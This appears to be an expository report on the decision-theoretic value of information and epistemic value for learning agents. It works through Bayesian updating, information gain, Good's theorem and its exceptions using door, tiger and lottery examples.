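# Epistemic value and the value of information for learning agents

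## Beliefs, rewards and why learning something can be worth a cost

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it makes an observation before it acts. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. For a doctor choosing a drug, a blood test takes time and money, but it is worth ordering if the benefit of a better choice outweighs them. Epistemic value is a related quantity from active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience. It measures how much an agent can expect to learn from an action, regardless of how it later uses that knowledge. Statisticians use such quantities to plan experiments, and designers of learning machines use them to get programs to explore.

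### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, a number called the reward follows each of the agent's actions, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Reward covers only the present moment. A state that pays nothing now may lead to states that pay a great deal, so the theory needs a value function, which gives the reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards:

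$$V(s) = E[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\,]$$

Here E stands for the expected (average) total, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the total. The total also depends on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

A corridor that leads to a prize has value, even though walking down it brings no immediate reward. Reading a map of the building brings no immediate reward either, but it can have value for the same reason if what the agent knows counts as part of its situation.

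### Two doors, a sign and a coin

We can compare the rival accounts numerically using a small decision problem. A prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, with equal odds. The agent may open one door and keep whatever it finds, or leave by a safe exit with a sure 0.6. Before deciding, it may consult a sign that points to the correct door with probability *q*. The sign is useless at *q* = 0.5 and infallible at *q* = 1. The agent may instead lift a cup to see how a tossed coin landed, which is unrelated to where the prize is. Either look may be free or have a cost.

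### What the agent believes

The agent in front of the doors does not know which state it is in, since "prize on the left" and "prize on the right" look the same from outside. Engineers model such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which the agent receives only signals of the true state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, divide the agent into two components. One maintains a belief state, which is a probability for every possible state of the world given all that the agent has observed. The other chooses an action from that belief state. The agent needs the probabilities as well as a best guess because the right action can depend on how sure it is. An agent that is lost may do well to ask for directions, while one with the same best guess and good grounds for it should walk on. When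 the agent computes its belief state correctly, its past actions and observations provide no further information about its current state.

Bayes' rule governs the update. For a state *s* and an observation *o*,

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(o)}$$

A sign with *q* = 0.8 points left with probability 0.8 if the prize is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. With both sides equally likely at first, the overall probability that it points left is 0.5. If it does, the new probability that the prize is on the left is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8.

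An agent can gain information by moving as well as by looking. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, with its goal in the third. The other three squares look identical, and the robot initially gives each of them a probability of one third. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. When it doesn't see the goal after this move, the probability of the westernmost square falls to 0.10 and that of the other two rises to 0.45 each. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability of the easternmost square rises to 0.736. The POMDP framework makes no formal division between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both.

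### What there is to learn, and how much

Uncertainty is epistemic if more observation could remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from irreducible randomness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but they can look up the Swahili word and can't find out the result of the toss in advance. Uncertainty about the coin under the cup is also epistemic, because the coin has already landed and looking would show which side is up, even though the answer is of no use at the doors.

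Whether uncertainty counts as reducible (epistemic) or irreducible (aleatoric) depends on what the learner may observe, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out. Two classes of object that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second becomes available. The meaning of "epistemic uncertainty" also varies between fields. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that contrasts physicists' usage with that of machine learning researchers, notes that machine learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce.

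Information theory puts numbers on all this. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A belief that gives two doors even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. After the sign with *q* = 0.8 points left, the belief is 0.8 against 0.2 and its entropy is 0.72 bits.

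The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one:

$$D = \sum_i p_i^{\text{new}} \log_2 \frac{p_i^{\text{new}}}{p_i^{\text{old}}}$$

The move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.28 bits. This equals the fall in entropy because the starting belief was uniform. In general, the two differ for a single observation, and an example in Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, shows how large the difference can be. An engine catches fire on one flight in a thousand, half of the flights with a fire crash, and no others do. A passenger who has seen nothing is almost certain of landing safely, with an entropy of 0.0062 bits (given in Commenges as 0.0043 nats). A passenger who sees flames thinks a crash and a safe landing are equally likely, and the entropy rises to one bit. The passenger is now less certain but has learned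 a great deal, since the divergence between the two beliefs is about 4.5 bits.

Before an observation, the agent can only average over what it might see. Expected information gain is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the belief before the observation to the belief after it. For the sign, it is 0.28 bits, since pointing right would move the belief as far as pointing left. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) sets out its main properties. It equals the average fall in entropy, which is also the mutual information between the observation and the unknown quantity. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are independent. The airline passenger fits this rule, because entropy averaged over the rare sight of flames and the common sight of a sound engine is 0.001 bits, down from 0.0062.

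Information gain is always about something in particular. The coin under the cup yields 1 bit about the coin and 0 bits about the doors, so an agent that counts bits of any kind would prefer it to the sign. In a more practical example, Huan and colleagues consider where to place one sensor in a field where a substance drifts from a source at an unknown location. The best spots for learning about the source differ markedly from the best spots for predicting the later concentration at a chosen place.

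### When knowledge is worth paying for

Reward was deliberately left out of these definitions. The measure goes back to Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which considered experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. Later work linked the measure to one special kind of decision. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that expected information gain is the value of an experiment to a forecaster whose score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, whereas an agent in front of two doors has other payoffs.

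A problem that Kaelbling and colleagues work through shows how information can be worth a loss of reward. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening its door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If it opens a door at random, its expected reward is −45. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of −6.5. After two growls from the left, the probability is 0.97 and the expected reward is about +6.7. Listening twice has reduced the agent's reward by 2 but made opening a door worthwhile. Over an unlimited run with discounting, the best policy is to listen until one side has two more growls than the other. If hearing is correct only 65 per cent of the time, the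 lead has to be five.

The tiger puzzle is still a standard test. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses a version in which the accuracy of listening ranges from 0.5 to 1, as the sign's accuracy *q* does. The two-door problem with a sign is a smaller, related problem that has a safe exit in place of the tiger.

The listening rule is based on the general fact that beliefs near certainty tend to have more value. An agent that is nearly certain can pick an action that suits the world, while an uncertain agent has to hedge. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that moving from an uncertain belief to a surer one is worthwhile only if the gain in value exceeds the reward given up to make the move. The statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent cannot expect to lose by looking when doing so requires giving up no reward.

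### Three ways for information to acquire value

The tiger puzzle has no reward for knowledge itself. Listening is valuable because it leads to better choices later, and an agent that plans correctly derives that value from the rewards on the doors. Real planners can miss this value. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes planners that estimate the worth of each action from simulated futures. Because listening delays the payoff, these planners often spend few simulations on it and estimate its worth badly. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tested two language-model agents in 40 runs of the puzzle, one with no record of its beliefs and one with a record in ordinary prose. Both averaged zero listens per run. Each had 32 successes and a mean return of −12, because the penalties for eight encounters with the tiger outweighed the 32 prizes.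 It is unclear why agents that didn't listen succeeded well above the rate of blind guessing, and this is only one toy problem. Still, the prose record made no difference to what the agent did, and the paper's explanation is that an agent needs explicit probabilities to accumulate evidence before it acts.

A designer can also pay for information directly. The usual method, according to Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, is to give the agent a weighted sum of two rewards,

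$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{ext}}$$

where the extrinsic reward comes from the task and the intrinsic reward from the agent's own experience, for instance from how much its beliefs have just changed. An agent of this kind may look under the cup even when the coin can do nothing for it at the doors.

The preference may instead come from training, without any reward for information or explicit calculation of its value. If agents that read the sign get more reward than agents that do not, a procedure that strengthens whatever behavior preceded reward will tend to produce agents that read the sign. Curiosity in animals is similar. Aubret and colleagues write that it brings no immediate survival advantage but leads an animal to acquire skills that do.

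Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, the worth of a thing as a means to something else, from final value, its worth for its own sake. Aubret and colleagues describe two pupils who illustrate the difference. One does the mathematics homework because it is interesting, the other to get a good grade. Derived value is purely instrumental. A reward for information makes information one of the things the agent maximises, so information has final value as measured by the agent's own reward, although the designer may have added the reward only to improve performance on the task. A preference that arose in training could be of either kind, and an observer could not tell which by watching the agent walk up to the sign.

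The phrase "epistemic value" has two meanings. In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, it means the worth of having accurate beliefs. In active inference, it means the expected information gain within expected free energy, the quantity an agent minimises when choosing what to do. An agent could score highly in the active-inference sense by learning many trivial facts, which an epistemologist might consider of little worth. From here on, this report uses the active-inference sense unless otherwise noted.

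The example of the two doors raises several questions. How much reward is the sign worth, and can free information ever do harm? How much early reward should an agent facing a long series of choices give up for knowledge it can use later, and how close do simple exploration bonuses come to the ideal answer? Do rewards for surprise or information lead agents to the sign or to the coin, and does the epistemic term in active inference avoid leading them to the coin? For trained agents, it is partly an empirical question how they come to seek information and whether they want it for its use or for itself. If almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek information, then information is what writers on AI safety call a convergent instrumental goal, something useful for a very wide range of ends. An agent may also be uncertain about its own objective or about the people who oversee it, and what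 it learns can then change what it tries to do and how far it defers to them.

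## The decision-theoretic value of information

Before looking at the sign, the agent in front of the two doors can work out what it would do without the sign, and what it would do if the sign pointed left or right. The value of the sign is the expected utility of the plan that uses it minus that of the plan that doesn't. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and in this example it is the reward.

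### Perfect and imperfect information

Let *U(a, s)* be the utility of action *a* when the true state is *s*, and let *p(s)* be the agent's belief. If the agent decides at once, the best it can expect is

$$V(p) = \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

If it will learn the state before deciding, it can pick the best action for each state. The value of that perfect information is

$$\text{VPI} = \sum_s p(s)\max_a U(a,s) - V(p)$$

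*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls this the cost of uncertainty, because it is also what the agent loses by not knowing the state.

Most observations leave some doubt. Suppose that a signal has possible results *o*, each with probability *P(o)*, and that Bayes' rule takes the agent to the belief *p*ₒ after the result *o*. The value of the signal is then

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_o P(o)\,V(p_o) - V(p)$$

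No signal can be worth more than perfect information, since an agent that knows the state can always do at least as well as one that has only the signal. An analyst can therefore calculate the value of perfect information and rule out any test that costs more, without knowing how accurate the test is.

At the doors, an agent that doesn't look at the sign takes the safe exit and gets 0.6, because either door has an expected reward of only 0.5. If it looks, it can open the door that the sign points to, for an expected reward of *q*, or still take the exit. The value of the sign is therefore *q* − 0.6 when that is positive and zero otherwise. A perfect sign is worth 0.4. A sign with *q* = 0.8 is worth 0.2, so the agent should give up at most 0.2 in reward to look. At *q* = 0.6 the sign is worth nothing, since following it is no better than taking the exit.

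These values depend on the agent's other options as well as on the sign. If the exit had a payoff of 0.9, the sign with *q* = 0.8 would be worthless and a perfect sign would be worth 0.1. If there were no exit, an agent without a sign would have to guess, so the two signs would be worth 0.3 and 0.5.

### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

The proof of Good's theorem is short, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through it. Define

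$$g(a,o) = \sum_s p(s)\,P(o \mid s)\,U(a,s)$$

This is the part of action *a*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is *o*. Exactly one result will occur, so adding *g(a, o)* over all the results gives the ordinary expected utility of *a*. An agent that decides without looking therefore gets

$$\max_a \sum_o g(a,o)$$

An agent that looks first picks the best action for the belief it then has. By Bayes' rule, *P(o)P(s | o)* equals *p(s)P(o | s)*, so the result *o* contributes the largest *g(a, o)* to its expected utility, and in total it gets

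$$\sum_o \max_a g(a,o)$$

Now let *a\** be the best action without looking. For each result, the largest *g(a, o)* is at least *g(a\*, o)*. Adding these inequalities over all the results gives

$$\sum_o \max_a g(a,o) \;\ge\; \sum_o g(a^*,o) \;=\; \max_a \sum_o g(a,o)$$

which is the theorem. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, observes that the two plans differ only in the order of adding and maximising. In plain terms, the informed agent can always ignore the signal and do what it would have done anyway.

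For the sign with *q* = 0.8, the values of *g* are as follows.

| Action | Sign points left | Sign points right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Open the right door | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Take the exit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The best total is 0.6. Taking the best entry in each column gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the difference is the 0.2 found above.

The gain is positive exactly when some possible result would make *a\** no longer a best action. The set of best actions can vary with the result even when the gain is zero, contrary to Torsell's claim that the gain is positive unless this set is the same after every result. When *q* = 0.6, the best actions are the exit and whichever door the sign points to. This set depends on the result, but the sign is worth nothing because the exit is a best action either way. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information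 and the epistemology of inquiry*, handles this case by requiring that the agent give some probability to evidence that would make its original choice suboptimal.

The theorem is about expected utility, so learning something true can still leave an agent worse off on a particular occasion. In an example of Pettigrew's, the weather is sunny, windy or rainy with equal probability. Staying indoors has a utility of 8 whatever the weather, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so the agent plans to stay in. It then learns that the day is sunny or windy, which raises the expected utility of going out to 10. It goes out, but the day is windy, so it gets 6 instead of the 8 it would have had indoors. Even so, the agent was right to find out whether it was raining, because doing so raised its expected utility from 8 to 9.33. It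 had a two-thirds chance of going out with an expected utility of 10 and a one-third chance of staying in for 8.

The proof assumes that making the observation does not itself reduce the agent's utility, and that it does not change the state or the available options. It also assumes that the agent is sure it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose well. The exceptions arise when one of these assumptions fails.

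### How the theorem came to be proved several times

Good published his proof in 1967 to answer a philosophical question. On one view of probability, a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. A horse then has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another relative to everything known about the race, and both are correct. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should bet on the basis of the larger body of evidence. Good answered that a bettor who uses it can expect to do better. He treated evidence already in hand as a record that the bettor could consult for free. Graves (1989) distinguishes deciding whether to use evidence one already has from deciding whether to gather new evidence, which involves time, and gives a version of the argument that makes the order of events explicit.

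Others had reached the result before Good. Torsell recounts that John Maynard Keynes raised much the same question in 1921 and found it "highly perplexing". The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a version of the theorem in a two-page note that he never published, which Skyrms found in Ramsey's papers in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published an argument of the same kind in 1931, soon after a year at Cambridge. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good acknowledged the influence of a treatment of "The Value of Sampling Information" in Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

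Hosiasson's argument concerned repeated bets, which Torsell illustrates with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.3. The average over the bag is 0.5, so two coins in five must be red. A bettor who wins 1 for each correct call and can't see the colours wins 0.5 per toss on average. A bettor who can see the colours calls heads on red and tails on blue, and wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74 on average. Pettigrew notes that Hosiasson also proved a more general result than Good's theorem, namely that more detailed evidence is worth at least as much as less detailed evidence about the same matter.

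### The value of information as a gap under a line

The theorem also has a geometric proof. With two possible states, the expected utility of each action is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief. *V(p)* is the height of the highest line at *p*, so its graph is piecewise linear (made of straight pieces) and convex (bending only upwards). If *p* is the probability that the prize is on the left, then *V(p)* is 1 − *p* for beliefs below 0.4, 0.6 for beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6, and *p* for beliefs above 0.6.

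When an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the average of its possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals its current belief. The sign with *q* = 0.8 moves the agent from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. A straight line between the points on the graph above 0.2 and 0.8 has a height of 0.8 at 0.5, which is the expected utility of deciding after looking. The graph's height there is 0.6, and the gap of 0.2 is the value of the sign. The gap is never negative, because a line between two points on a convex graph never runs below the graph, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. With *q* = 0.6, the two new beliefs are the ends of the flat stretch, so the line lies along the graph and the sign has no value.

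Ramsey drew this graph for an agent who can adjust the amount of an action continuously. The best amount then shifts with every change in belief and the graph has no straight stretches, so any even slightly relevant observation has some value. Straight stretches appear when the agent has only a few options, as in the door example.

Skyrms uses the same picture to show that the theorem doesn't require the agent to learn a fact with certainty. A glimpse in poor light may only make something more probable, and a new belief may even come from thinking rather than observation. The theorem still holds as long as the agent's present belief is the average of the beliefs it expects to have.

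### Bits compared with utility

The coin under the cup provides 1 bit but is worth nothing. Counting only bits about the prize excludes it, but the number of bits still doesn't match the value. A perfect sign provides 1 bit about the prize, a sign with *q* = 0.8 provides 0.278 bits, and a sign with *q* = 0.6 provides 0.029 bits but is also worth nothing.

An observation that provides more bits about the prize can even be worth less. Suppose the agent can listen for a bell, which rings with probability 0.5 if the prize is on the left and never rings if it is on the right. The agent hears the bell with probability 0.25 and is then certain that the prize is on the left. Silence lowers the probability that the prize is on the left to one third, so the agent opens the right door. The bell provides 0.311 bits, more than the sign with *q* = 0.8. But the agent's expected reward with the bell is 0.25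 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75, so the bell is worth 0.15, while the sign is worth 0.2.

The difference arises because a change of belief is worth something only if it changes the choice. Frankel and Kamenica give the example of an agent choosing between two actions, one of which is better when the agent's probability is above 0.5 and the other when it is below. News that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth much more than news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9, because only the first changes the choice.

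A measure of information can be the value of news in some decision problem only if it is never negative and is zero for news that leaves the belief unchanged. The expected total from two signals must also be the same whichever arrives first. Euclidean distance between beliefs does not qualify. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does, because it is the value of news to a forecaster with a logarithmic score, who suffers an infinite loss after giving the truth a probability of zero. No decision problem with finite utilities has entropy as its cost of uncertainty.

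Another of their results helps explain what bits measure. With two possible states, every simple choice between two actions has a cutoff *r*, the probability at which the better action changes. Information gain is the sum of a signal's value over all such choices, each weighted by 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)). The weight grows without limit as *r* approaches 0 or 1, so choices that call for near-certainty count heavily. The agent at the doors faces just one choice, with cutoffs at 0.4 and 0.6.

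### A ceiling on value from information gain

Information gain does at least limit how much an observation can be worth in a single decision. Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let *a*ₒ be the best action after the result *o*. The agent could also have taken *a*ₒ without looking, so *V(p)* is at least the expected utility of *a*ₒ under the old belief. Therefore

$$V(p_o) - V(p) \;\le\; \sum_s \big(p_o(s) - p(s)\big)\,U(a_o,s)$$

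The right-hand side is as large as it can be when *U* is 1 in every state that has become more probable and 0 in every other state. It then equals the total probability that has moved from some states to others, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance to the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats. The last step is to average over the possible results. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so if *I* is the expected information gain in nats,

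$$\text{VOI} \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

The three signs obey the limit, with or without the exit.

| Sign | Information gain (nats) | Upper limit on value | Value with the exit | Value without the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1 | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| *q* = 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.310 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| *q* = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.1 |

Without the exit, the value is very close to the limit at *q* = 0.6, and the ratio between them approaches 1 as *q* falls towards 0.5. So no smaller multiple of the square root would hold as a general limit.

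For utilities on another scale, the limit is multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest utility. In the tiger puzzle, that difference is 110. Listening once provides 0.27 nats of information, so the limit is about 40. For an agent that must open a door, listening once is worth 38.5 before subtracting the penalty for listening.

The information gain has to be about the states that affect the agent's utility, so the limit for the coin is zero. Because the inequality sets only an upper limit, an observation that provides a lot of information may be worth nothing, although one that provides little cannot be worth much in one decision.

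### When one signal is better for every decision

The bell and the sign show that the better of two signals can depend on the decision. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved when it doesn't. Garbling a signal means adding noise to its result in a way that doesn't depend on the true state. For example, reversing the sign with *q* = 0.8 at random one time in three makes it point to the prize with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, so the sign with *q* = 0.6 is a garbled version of it.

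A garbled signal is never worth more than the original, because an agent with the original could add the noise itself. Hosiasson's result about more detailed evidence is the special case in which the garbling leaves out details. Blackwell's theorem establishes the converse. If one signal is worth at least as much as another to every agent, whatever the agent's utilities, then the second is a garbled version of the first.

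Many pairs of signals have no such relation. With the exit at 0.6, the sign with *q* = 0.8 is worth more than the bell. With the exit at 0.9, the sign is worth nothing, because the agent would still leave after seeing it. The bell is still worth 0.025, because one time in four it makes the agent certain enough to open the left door. So neither signal can be a garbled version of the other, and neither is more informative for every agent. Information gain is always consistent with Blackwell's ranking, because it is the value of a signal to one kind of agent, the logarithmic forecaster. But it also ranks pairs like the bell and the sign, which other agents can reasonably rank differently.

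### Why the values of two signals do not add up

Suppose the agent finds two folded slips of paper, each with a 0 or a 1 on it. The prize is on the left if the numbers match and on the right if they differ, and each number is independently equally likely to be 0 or 1. Reading one slip alone leaves the odds even, so it provides 0 bits about the prize and is worth nothing. Reading both provides 1 bit and is worth 0.4.

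Two ordinary signs can have the same effect. A single sign with *q* = 0.6 is worth nothing, but suppose there are two, which err independently. They agree with probability 0.52, and when they agree, they are right with probability 0.69, which is high enough to make opening a door worthwhile. If they disagree, the agent takes the exit. The pair is worth 0.048.

Signals can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. For example, two copies of a perfect sign are worth no more than one. Two independent signs with *q* = 0.8 are worth 0.2 each but only 0.232 as a pair, because the second sign rarely changes what the agent would do after seeing the first.

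The values do add up if the signals are valued in sequence. The value of the first signal, plus the expected value of the second once the agent has seen the first, always equals the value of the pair. This equality underlies Frankel and Kamenica's requirement that order should make no difference on average. For the slips, the sum is 0 + 0.4 whichever one the agent unfolds first.

An agent that evaluates each observation separately can therefore reject observations that are worth making together. If unfolding a slip costs 0.01, it will unfold neither slip, although unfolding both would cost only 0.02 and be worth 0.4. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to plan several observations ahead.

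### When a little information is worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value at the margin. For example, the sign's value stays at zero as *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and only then begins to increase. When an agent has a limited set of options and clearly prefers one, it will still prefer that option after a slight change of belief.

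Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that because free information never has negative value, it must have increasing returns over some range if its marginal value starts at zero and it isn't useless. This matters when accuracy has a price. Suppose that a sign costs 0.5 for each unit of accuracy above 0.5. A sign with *q* = 0.6 costs 0.05 and is worth nothing. At *q* = 0.7 the agent breaks even, and a perfect sign costs 0.25 and is worth 0.4. The agent should buy a perfect sign or none at all, and if it tried a slightly informative sign first, it might wrongly conclude that signs aren't worth buying.

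The result has exceptions. Without the exit, the agent is indifferent between the doors at even odds, so the slightest hint can decide its choice. The value of the sign is then *q* − 0.5, which rises as soon as *q* exceeds 0.5. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a property of the signal alone that guarantees a marginal value of zero for every agent, whatever its payoffs. The condition is tight because a signal without this property has a non-zero marginal value for some set of payoffs. Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of states and signal results, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* extends their conclusion to a more general setting.

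How one measures the amount of information also matters. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure makes the value of information concave throughout, meaning that returns never increase, while another almost never does. The doors example shows how the measure can matter. Suppose that the agent buys a chance of seeing a perfect sign and otherwise sees a blank board. A 10 per cent chance is worth 0.04 and a 20 per cent chance is worth 0.08, with no initial stretch where the value is zero. A 2.9 per cent chance provides the same 0.029 bits on average as a sign with *q* = 0.6. The chance is worth about 0.012 because a perfect sign can change what the agent does, but the sign with *q* = 0.6 is worth nothing because it is too weak to do so.

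## When free information is worth nothing or does harm

According to Good's theorem, free information is at worst worthless. But it can do harm if the agent doesn't ignore a signal when it should, or if ignoring the signal no longer leads to the same outcome as never having received it.

The theorem rests on several premises, each of which can fail. The agent must maximise expected utility, have precise, countably additive probabilities, and be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. Getting the information must not change the outcomes or the options, nobody else may react to the agent having it, and the agent's later self must share its present aims.

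### Agents that dislike risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of choice for agents that care about risk in a way that expected utility does not allow. Such an agent values an option by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by *r(p)*, where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r(p)* = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have *r(p)* = *p*², so an even chance of gaining 1 unit of utility is worth only 0.25.

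Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives this cautious agent a choice between two lotteries.

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The first lottery has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 0.28. The second has a value of −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.14, so the agent prefers the first. Suppose the agent can find out for free whether state 3 is the true one. If state 3 is ruled out, the agent will switch to the second lottery, which is then worth 1.22, while the first is worth 1.11. If state 3 is true, both lotteries pay nothing. An agent that looks therefore ends up with the second lottery's payoffs in every state, and it currently values those at 0.14, half the value of choosing the first lottery without looking.

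Preferences of this general kind are common. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* discusses the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer 10 chances in 100 of $5 million to 11 chances in 100 of $1 million. Most of them also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with 10 chances in 100 of $5 million, 89 of $1 million and 1 of nothing. If each option is run as a lottery with 100 tickets, the options in each pair differ only on the first 11 tickets, and both pairs offer the same choice on those tickets. Someone who learns that the winning ticket is among those 11 must therefore become willing, in one of the two pairs, to take the option they now reject.

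Some philosophers conclude that these preferences are irrational, since a bookmaker could charge such a person a dollar to choose without looking. Defenders reply that the person isn't wasting the dollar, because they know they would choose differently after looking. Ye keeps the preferences but changes how the agent acts on them. Ye argues that more evidence is always preferable for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan was best before it looked. In the example, the agent would plan to take the first lottery whatever it found out, so looking would do no harm. The harm comes from combining this attitude to risk with making a new choice after each result.

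### Agents without precise probabilities

An agent may have too little evidence to settle on a single probability. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, considers someone who can say only that Germany's probability of winning the next World Cup is between 0.1 and 0.9. This person must either pay 0.5 or bet on whether the result "matches" the toss of a fair coin. They win 1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. Otherwise they lose 1. Because the coin is fair, the probability of a match is exactly 0.5 whatever Germany's chances are. The bet therefore has an expected value of 0, which is better than paying 0.5, so the person takes it.

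If the person sees the coin land heads before choosing, the bet becomes a bet on Germany. Its probability of winning now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and its expected value from −0.8 to 0.8. If the coin lands tails, it becomes a bet against Germany, with the same ranges. Statisticians call this widening dilation. Someone who judges each option by its lowest expected value will prefer to pay 0.5 however the coin lands. They can foresee this, so they should prefer not to see the coin. The coin resembles one of the two folded slips in the earlier example, which on its own was useless but not harmful to an agent with precise probabilities.

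In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to the prediction. Ignoring the coin would avoid the dilation and leave the bet as attractive as before.

In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele focus instead on the decision rule, and favour rules that only permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require it. One permissive rule rejects an option only if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. After the toss, neither the bet nor the payment of 0.5 is better under every probability, so the agent may still take the bet. The agent may also choose to pay, so this rule weakens the exception but doesn't remove it.

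### Agents that might misread the evidence

Suppose the agent at the two doors thinks that, if it looks at the coin under the cup, there is a probability ε that it will take heads to mean the prize is on the left and tails to mean it is on the right. It would then open a door, for an expected reward of 0.5, instead of taking the exit for 0.6. Its expected reward after looking is therefore 0.6 − 0.1ε, so it should refuse a free look for any ε above zero, even if it would never actually make this mistake.

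Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that relevant evidence can be harmful in the same way. A coin of unknown bias is about to land twice, and a woman called Ann may see the first toss before betting on the second. She can stay out, make a modest bet that wins or loses 1, or make a bold bet that wins 2 or loses 10. If she updates correctly, she will give a probability of 2/3 to a second toss like the first, and the modest bet will have an expected value of 1/3. With probability ε, however, she will overreact and become so confident that she makes the bold bet. By her present lights that bet has an expected value of −2. Looking is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. (Neth has Ann become 90 per cent confident, but the two bets are equally attractive at exactly that level, so her confidence has to be slightly higher.)

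The result generalises to every agent that has any doubt about its own updating, provided its errors are unrelated to which act is best. For such an agent, there is some possible choice in which free evidence does harm. The doubt never makes evidence more valuable. Neth argues that the doubt is reasonable because how an agent will update is an empirical question. People commit the gambler's fallacy, a stroke can damage a brain, and any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction. The same doubt may explain why teachers grade papers without seeing names and why investors avoid checking their shares every day. This motive differs from avoiding news because the news is unpleasant.

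How much this matters depends on how likely the mistake is and how much harm it would do. Ann should look if she puts her chance of overreacting below one in seven. In the doors example, reading a sign with *q* = 0.8 is worthwhile unless the agent has more than a one-in-three chance of following it backwards. An agent that updates fairly reliably can therefore still follow Good's advice for most choices, though without a guarantee.

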